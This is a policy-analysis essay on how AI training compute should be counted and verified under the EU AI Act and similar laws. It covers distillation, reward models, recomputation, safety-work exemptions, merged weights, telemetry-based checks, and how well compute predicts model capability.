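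Counting all of the teacher's training compute also doesn't reflect how much the student learned. If the company fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on ten thousand of the teacher's answers, a full count would put this small model above 3×10^25 FLOP, which is absurd if the aim is to identify the most capable models. Heim and co-authors make the broader point that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into an improvement in its student. Even if a developer could measure the improvement, it would have no reliable way to express it in FLOP.

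Casper and colleagues' proposed rule would close only part of the gap. If the invented company had used another developer's open model as its teacher, their exemption for free resources would reduce the total from 4.9×10^25 to 1.9×10^25. They argue that the origins of open resources are often poorly documented and that anyone can already get these resources without effort. But a student model can learn as much from an open teacher as from a private one of the same quality.

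If the developer queries another company's closed model, it would have to use the price it paid to estimate the compute that generated the answers. It would usually have no way of knowing how much compute went into training the model.

The EU may be able to regulate some unreleased teachers directly. The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. An unreleased teacher might meet that condition, and the hypothetical teacher's training compute is well above 10^25 FLOP. The company would then have to assess the teacher's risks, although the same duties wouldn't automatically apply to the student. The Commission could still designate the student as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities.

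On balance, it seems right to exclude the teacher's compute from the total but still record it. Itemised reporting would let a developer state that compute separately, along with how much of the student's training data came from the teacher. A regulator could then look more closely at heavily distilled models without treating the teacher's FLOP as equivalent to the student's.

### Reward models and preference data

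The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and other helper models. Heim and co-authors would usually count only the compute used to run these models, but would count the training of both models when two learn from each other during training. This happens in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones.

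Their most detailed example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used Direct Preference Optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. First, several models answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. The developers then selected pairs of answers, calculated how likely a reference copy of the model was to produce each one, and trained the model to favour the better answers.

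Heim and co-authors would exclude the prompts, answers and grades, since other developers could reuse them. They would count the final training and the reference copy's calculations, because these depend on the model itself:

(6 + 2) × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one part in 80,000 of the 4×10^25 FLOP given for training the original model. Counting this step hardly changes the total, although the step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

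Much more computation can be involved when a developer trains a powerful reward model and uses it to score millions of answers. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI researchers attributed much of their 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a general-purpose verifier.

### Failed runs and recomputation

Casper and colleagues object to excluding recomputation and discarded branches because this lets developers omit large parts of their work. They would also count theoretically unnecessary operations, such as multiplications by zero, if the hardware performs them.

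Their argument for counting recomputation is weak. If the invented company had bought chips with more memory, it could have trained the same model without the extra 3×10^24 FLOP. Counting recomputation would raise the updates-only total from 9.6×10^24 to 1.26×10^25 FLOP and put the model above the EU threshold only because its chips had too little memory. The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation for this reason.

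The proposal by Heim and co-authors to average the design-based and hardware-based estimates could bring it back in. If the design-based estimate is 9.8×10^24 and the hardware-based one also includes recomputation, the geometric mean is

√(9.8 × 12.8) × 10^24 ≈ 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure is above the threshold, but it includes recomputation, which meets neither of the two tests for inclusion. The developer would have to subtract the recomputation before averaging.

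Failed runs are a harder case, because they can help produce a better model. A company that uses 5×10^24 FLOP to find which settings work may need less compute for the successful run. But the same lessons may also help with its next ten models, or with a competitor's if the company publishes them. Heim and co-authors therefore treat experiments as contributions to the field rather than to one model. Casper and colleagues concede that any boundary between general research and work on a particular model will be partly arbitrary.

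The European Commission does not count compute used in experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This wording may become outdated if AI agents choose the experiments, interpret the results and adjust the training settings themselves, because it would be unclear whether only humans had learned the lessons. Read literally, the exclusion could require a developer that automates its research to count experiments that a competitor with human researchers is allowed to leave out.

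A developer shouldn't be able to exclude a run just by calling it a failure. If the final model uses weights from an abandoned run, or trains on private data that the run generated, the run's computation contributed directly to the final model, and the Commission's rules would count it towards the total.

### Whether to exempt safety work

If safety training counts towards a threshold, a developer close to that threshold has a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work that only reduces risks. Their examples include filtering images of child sexual abuse from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national-security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check.

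Heim and co-authors oppose exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from capability training. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can both reduce harmful mistakes and make the model more useful. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk of "safetywashing", in which developers present capability work as safety work.

The European Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), from the total, but it counts safety fine-tuning because that updates the model's parameters.

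This seems the best of the three approaches, since tests leave the model unchanged and safety training currently takes little compute. The preference training of Tülu 405B was far too small to affect its legal status. Heim and co-authors roughly estimate that even supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B for all purposes took only about 1% of its pre-training compute. A developer is unlikely to skip safety training to lower its compute total by a fraction of a percent.

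Data filtering can take more compute. Running a 10-billion-parameter safety filter over 15 trillion tokens would take 3×10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the invented model's pre-training. The guidelines don't mention filtering, but if it only removes illegal material, there is little reason to count it under the Commission's general rule. The case for an exemption would be stronger if developers started to use a tenth of their compute for safety training.

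### Merged and inherited weights

A developer can combine several trained models by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to train the weights that go into the combination. Heim and co-authors do the same but specify that compute shared between the models counts only once. If a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 2.5×10^24 FLOP each, and then merges them, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Adding the full totals of the two versions would give 1.7×10^25 FLOP, because it would count the base model twice.

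When a developer uses existing models as starting points for parts of a new one, Heim and co-authors would count only the training compute of the largest existing model. Combining ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts would therefore give a total of 10^25 FLOP before further training, whereas the Commission's guidelines appear to require counting the full 10^26.

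Neither figure is a good measure of what the combined model can do. Counting all ten models probably overstates its capability, because models trained on similar data learn much of the same material, while counting only one leaves out whatever the other nine add. Heim and co-authors admit that developers could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They found no evidence of this in practice and chose the rule for simplicity.

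### The EU's 30% margin

The European Commission's 30% margin is a share of the reported figure, so if the invented company reports 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the true total can be anywhere from 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25. That range includes the two smaller totals for the model, 9.6×10^24 and 9.8×10^24, but the total for all upstream work, 4.9×10^25, is far above it.

A regulator who sees only the final figure can't tell which of the three narrower rules the company used. But the error margin doesn't entitle the company to choose among them. The Commission introduced the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. A company that knows it used 1.2×10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data can't leave out that compute and call the difference an estimation error.

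An estimate made in good faith can still put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider could report slightly less than 10^25 when the true total is almost 1.3×10^25, and still be within the permitted margin of error. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate, so that an inspector can check these as well as the total.

### When a provider must notify the Commission

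A provider's estimate before pre-training must include the computation planned for later stages. The invented model's pre-training takes only 9.0×10^24 FLOP, but if the company already plans to use the private synthetic data and do the reinforcement learning, it knows that the total will reach 1.1×10^25. The two-week period for notifying the European Commission therefore begins immediately, even if training has not started. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

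If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, including after release. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells them under new names. If the invented company had skipped the synthetic data and kept its total at 9.8×10^24 FLOP, it would still cross the threshold if later rounds of training added more than 2×10^23 FLOP. Counting training done after release goes further than recital 111, which refers to work done "prior to deployment", but it prevents a provider from avoiding the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing its training later.

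A provider that contests its model's classification must comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission reviews the challenge. A total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP would help the invented company's case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Promising to add safeguards would not help, because the Commission sees them as ways to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

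Heim and co-authors suggest that developers notify the regulator in stages, starting when they commit computing resources, usually three to four weeks before training. They would send more information after training and again when they finalise the model. This would give the regulator early warning without expecting developers to describe capabilities that don't exist yet.

### When another company modifies the model

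Further training by a different company falls under the one-third rule. For the invented model, the limit is a third of 1.1×10^25, or about 3.7×10^24 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the fallback limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A modification that took 3.5×10^24 FLOP would therefore make the company a provider only if the fallback limit applied.

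The difference can be much greater for larger models. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use 3.3×10^26 FLOP before crossing the limit, a hundred times as much as one that doesn't know. The original developer can make compliance harder for its customers by keeping secret how much compute it used.

The European Commission uses a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. With a fixed limit, training on the same data might make a company the provider of a large model but not of a small one. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model needs to document only its own changes and training data, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the company must meet the full systemic-risk duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's service, which of them counts as the modifier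 may depend on who controls the weights.

Under the rule, a modified model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without any provider having systemic-risk duties for it. For example, if the original model took 8×10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25. But the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original, so the second company doesn't normally become a provider. If it had added 2.7×10^24, or 34%, it would have become one, and its cumulative total would apparently include the compute used to train the inherited weights.

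One third is also a high threshold, because less post-training than that can change a model substantially. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. This training took about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If another company had done the same work, the one-third rule would not normally have made it a provider. The Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, however, because it calls the ratio only indicative and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

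## Checking a developer's figure from outside

Existing rules on training compute rely on what developers report. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a company calculates its own total, and neither law provides a technical way to measure it independently. The European Commission can ask a provider to explain its assumptions, but the explanation comes from the same company as the figure. Relying on the company may be tolerable within one jurisdiction, where a regulator can penalise it for misleading statements. A treaty that prohibited large training runs would need stronger checks, because rival governments could hardly rely on each other's reports.

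An outsider can estimate total training compute from public information, as Epoch AI does for many models. The alternative is to take readings from the hardware, which researchers have so far tried for this purpose only on very small systems.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed totals

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, each compute figure comes from one of five sources. Developers report some of the figures, and Epoch AI calculates the rest from the model's design and training data, the chips and training time, the cost of training, or the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers the design-based method to the hardware-based one because the latter usually requires guessing the chips' utilisation.

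ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much an outsider may have to assume. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the total would be 1.35×10^22.

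Compute estimates based on training cost are even less precise. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred a total between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP and recorded a figure of 3.4×10^25.

When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the score of the developer's model. The final estimate is the median across the benchmarks. Because newer models get better scores from the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

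This method doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but judges from their performance and OpenAI's resources that they were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Outside estimators can also override the arithmetic with their own judgement. Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4×10^24, below the EU threshold. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed the company's previous model, Inflection-2, which had a reported total of 10^25, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had taken at least as much compute and listed it at 10^25. That is a reasonable guess, although better algorithms could equally explain the improvement.

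Even an accurate estimate may not be the figure a law requires. Like the Commission, Epoch AI counts every operation equally at any precision. It also includes the pre-training of any base model the developer built on. But it describes fine-tuning inconsistently. *Estimation* puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the definition Our World in Data reproduces includes it in the total. Neither description mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's cumulative total includes if the provider keeps the data private.

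### How far the estimates can be wrong

Epoch AI labels each record by confidence. With 90% probability, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A detailed disclosure by the developer gets a "confident" label, while a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast might get a "likely" one. The label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests.

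These ranges are wide compared with the gaps between legal thresholds. A "likely" estimate must reach 10^26 FLOP before its whole range is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, and a "speculative" one must reach 3.1×10^26.

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. It left out some models individually and the three Llama 3 models as a group.

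| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B, by itself | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
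| Llama 3 405B, with its family | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For two models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, the estimate was above the EU threshold when the real total was below it. Five of the seven estimates were too high, but seven tests are too few to establish a bias.

Developers had already disclosed the compute for these models, so the test is easier than predicting a figure that a secretive company reveals later. The closest thing to that harder test came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The figure includes reinforcement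 learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

McCandlish didn't give totals for individual models, and Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no Claude model from 2026, so the statement can't confirm or refute any estimate on that list. It is consistent with a known weakness of the benchmark method, which overstates a model's compute if that model gets better results from each operation than the models used to fit the curves. Epoch AI gave this as a reason not to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch had estimated that way.

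### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it labels only nine of the estimates "high-precision" and gives no figure for eight of the models. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, though Epoch AI can't rule out that they exceed it.

Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. Claude Opus 4 may have fallen below that level, since Epoch AI's own range for it runs from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

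The list stops in mid-2025, so both counts are now far too low. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's data was about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic, at least, has trained fewer models above that threshold than its models' performance would imply.

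Any such count also depends on what companies publish. Epoch AI leaves out models that nobody has announced, and about half of the 1,102 models it considers notable have no compute figure. Many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones, which regulators most want to know about.

### Estimating FLOP from power use

Chips use energy when they calculate, so an inspector might be able to work out how much training took place without seeing the code, the data or the model. A researcher tested this in 2026 on a machine with two V100 chips. The estimator used the chips' power draw, the activity of their memory and the traffic on the link between them:

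FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory, link traffic and overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher found how much energy operations use by running workloads with a known number of them. A tool in PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, calculated the true count from the sizes of the matrices being multiplied.

The workloads were small transformers of many shapes, training on random tokens. The researcher began with 91 configurations and dropped three that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time. Each of the other 88 ran ten times. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

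The original formula had a median error of 15.1%. Using power readings alone, without the memory and link readings, reduced the error to 12.9%. If that held elsewhere, it would help inspectors, because power is relatively easy to meter. A small neural network that used all three signals did best, with a median error of 10.4% on configurations it had not seen. That is well within the Commission's 30% margin, although the worst cases could still fall outside it.

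When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%. With an error of that size, an inspector could estimate a run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP at slightly below 10^25.

An earlier test by the same researcher measured power and memory activity for 21 configurations on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with a built-in GPU. The estimates had an average error of 4.5% and almost no bias toward high or low values. However, in 59% of the random splits, the estimator was off by more than 10% on at least one workload. Moving to larger hardware doesn't seem to have made the problem easier, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the Jetson figure is a mean and the V100 figure is a median.

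Both machines are far smaller than a data centre. Even at their full 16-bit peak, two V100s would need almost 1,300 years to perform 10^25 operations. The V100 workloads all used 16-bit numbers, whereas many large runs mix formats that take different amounts of energy per operation. The researcher also kept only workloads that made heavy use of the chips, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where chips often sit idle.

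Adding up readings from thousands of chips wouldn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Random errors on individual chips would tend to cancel out, but the estimator's accuracy also varied with the design of the model, and in a large run most chips work on the same model. If the estimator reads 15% low for that design, it will read about 15% low on all of those chips, and the total will be about 15% low too.

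### Open telemetry as a shared reference

Researchers need readings from real training runs to improve these methods. Leading companies have the data but are unlikely to publish it, and independent researchers rarely have access to large clusters. A 2026 proposal therefore starts with publicly funded computing centres, which would publish their chips' telemetry (routine readings such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use) and label what each job was doing.

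The proposal is to start in Switzerland, where the developers of the open model Apertus used a public cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Other centres could add data from different hardware, and researchers could use the shared archive to test competing methods on the same runs. Over time this might grow into an international measurement body with a common standard. The proposal draws a comparison with satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in 2019, volunteers built an independent monitoring network within roughly two months. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals openly in a published format.

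GPU telemetry is harder to collect because it stays inside the data centre unless the operator releases it. The proposal acknowledges that voluntary publication would mainly cover organisations nobody is worried about. A company might also take part to look cooperative while avoiding real inspection. These are good reasons not to treat the archive as verification, but they matter less if its purpose is calibration, because inspectors need honest public runs to learn what normal readings look like.

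### Logs that add up operations across many chips

Another approach would be for each chip to count its own operations in every period, ideally by number format, and digitally sign the record so that an inspector could detect later changes. The inspector would then add up the records from every chip in the training run. For example, if 10,000 H100s work at 40% of their 16-bit peak, each will log about 3.4×10^19 operations a day. Together they will log about 3.4×10^23 a day and pass 10^25 after 29 days.

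Part of an outside check already works, since readings from the chip counters that Pedersen and colleagues tested closely matched those from the developers' software on average. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and the operator controlled the measurement software. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator can't rely on the same readings, because current telemetry includes no proof that it is genuine.

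Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who study telemetry as a way to detect hidden training, propose remedies including a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, an authenticated channel for sending the readings, and a check that the monitoring software is intact when it starts. No one has yet shown that such a system works across a large cluster against an operator who wants to defeat it.

The log would also have to be complete. If the inspector's list omitted 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, the total would be 10% too low even though every signature was valid. Clusters also usually run many jobs at once, so someone has to establish which chips were used for which model, including chips that joined the run late or replaced faulty ones.

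### What the computation was for

If a developer's design-based total agrees with an independent reading from the hardware, a large arithmetic mistake or a large amount of unreported work on those machines becomes unlikely. A hardware figure based on model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is not independent, so it cannot be used for this check.

Agreement on the total doesn't show what the operations were for. Telemetry can help a little. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on chip readings taken once a second, and it identified training with 98.2% accuracy across different hardware when operators acted in good faith.

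But the law also counts some computation other than training. Chips run a finished model both to generate private synthetic data and to answer customers' questions, but only the first use counts towards the EU total. A power meter would also pick up failed experiments and recomputation, which the Commission usually excludes. An inspector would need job records, or someone inside the company, to sort the computation into the right categories.

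### What checking costs developers

Most of the information that would make a compute total easy to check is commercially sensitive. The hardware method keeps the model's design private but reveals how many chips the developer used and how well it used them. Researchers have shown that signals leaking from a chip can reveal parts of a model's design, so physical readings are less private than they may seem.

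The total alone can help competitors, who can compare it with the model's performance to see how efficient the developer's methods are. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that releasing Anthropic's figure would hurt the company competitively but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure secret. Such openness is still unusual. When Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve the same day, Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data.

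One compromise is to let outsiders see the evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to host evaluators from several independent organisations, with access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how Anthropic divides its compute between activities, which power readings and chip logs don't show.

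The public might not learn much from an outside evaluator's review. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). This arrangement might work better for training compute, because a regulator mainly needs one number, which an evaluator could confirm without revealing the model's design.

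## How well training compute predicts capability

Even a verified total for training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Training compute predicts loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, more reliably than it predicts particular abilities. Better algorithms, post-training and the compute a model uses while answering further weaken the link between training compute and abilities.

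### What scaling laws predict

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models of different sizes with the same method and fit a formula to the results. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the rest shrinks as a power of compute:

loss ≈ irreducible loss + a × C^(−b)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and found that the exponent b was 0.093. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 19%, since 10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.81. The Chinchilla study, which used different data and a different tokenizer, found an exponent of 0.154, which gives a reduction of about 30%.

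The pattern also appears across models from different developers. A study by Heim and co-authors for the Joint Research Centre reproduces an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly have lower loss. The study gives no measure of how closely the models follow the trend. The models also come from different years, so some of the improvement is due to better methods.

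A regulator can't tell from a model's lower loss whether it can, say, find security flaws in software. According to Heim and co-authors, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them.

### From loss to test scores

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain finds that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on this test. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points to accuracy. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition math problems, the increase was about 17 points, but the trend was much noisier.

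*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their training compute, calculated as 6ND. Compute, developer and release period together explain 53% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.526). Compute alone explains 32%, or 45% among models from ten major developers.

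In this regression, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after an adjustment for guessing. It would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, but a score of 80% only to about 90%.

The 32% figure may understate the importance of compute, because the sample includes many fine-tuned versions of the same models. 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. Versions of one base model have almost the same recorded compute, so compute can't explain why their scores differ.

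Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the most capable models' performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between the two. The extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the regression predicts.

That result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4×10^27 FLOP, which is more than four times the highest total Epoch AI had recorded for any model by December 2026. The slope is also uncertain. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. If the smaller slope is right and GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, scale would explain about half of the improvement.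 However, when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

Broader measures of capability also rise with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models and finds that the score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the length of task a model can complete rises with compute in a similar way.

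### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. Despite the name, it includes gains from better data. Ho and colleagues start from

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three Llama families, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

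e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

But k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

Other estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including a factor of 3 from the analysis of 231 models, and gives a best guess of 10. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

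The last column of the table shows how far a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall in two years to keep covering the same capabilities. Two years is the time between the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction factor | Evidence | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated | 2.3×10^24 |
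| Analysis of 231 models | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Loss | 1.1×10^24 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | Length of tasks | 8×10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | MMLU-Pro | 8×10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 38 benchmarks | 2.8×10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | Judgement, including post-training | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60 | Most efficient model at each level | 2.8×10^21 |

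If Epoch AI's best guess is right, capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 10^23 FLOP in 2026. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least training compute, while Mertens and colleagues estimate progress shared by the whole field. MIRI's figure also depends on subjective weights for the capability levels. Epoch AI reports a median of 16 for the same analysis.

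A steady yearly rate may also be misleading. Mertens and colleagues report a total gain of 7.5 times over about 19 months, which the table converts to a yearly figure. In their regression, the whole gain had occurred by the first half of 2024, and there was no further shared progress in the next nine months.

Separating the effects of algorithms and compute is also hard because both improved at the same time. Epoch AI's article cites a critic who argued that the growth rate in the 231-model analysis could be up to nine times too high.

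### Whether the gains depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined savings were less than a factor of ten.

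They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla study's better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

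If most algorithmic progress comes from methods that help only at large scale, thresholds for small training runs should become outdated more slowly than thresholds for large ones. A treaty that capped compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not use these methods and would struggle to discover them.

The extrapolation is long, however. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the level in question. Mertens and colleagues also found large compute reductions for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Including smaller developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

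Better training data could reconcile these findings, since Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the measured progress. Its best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by differences in their design. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on scale-dependence to protect a low threshold.

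### Post-training and distillation

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems, can add much more capability per operation than further pre-training. In its essay with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

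At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond would take about 260 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests a smaller factor, with reasoning techniques letting a developer get the same performance from roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies by benchmark. Even a tenfold saving is as large as the gap between the EU and California thresholds.

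Narrow skills can take even less compute. Heim and co-authors describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% of the original training compute. They add that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason flexibly across subjects.

Most published compute totals for distilled models, like the EU's, leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, so distilled models look unusually efficient. Some of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from uncounted teacher compute.

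### Compute spent when the model is used

A reasoning model can often do better by generating more text before it answers, making several attempts and choosing one, or using tools such as a web browser. None of this changes its training compute. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 includes some of this effect because o1 also thinks for longer, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

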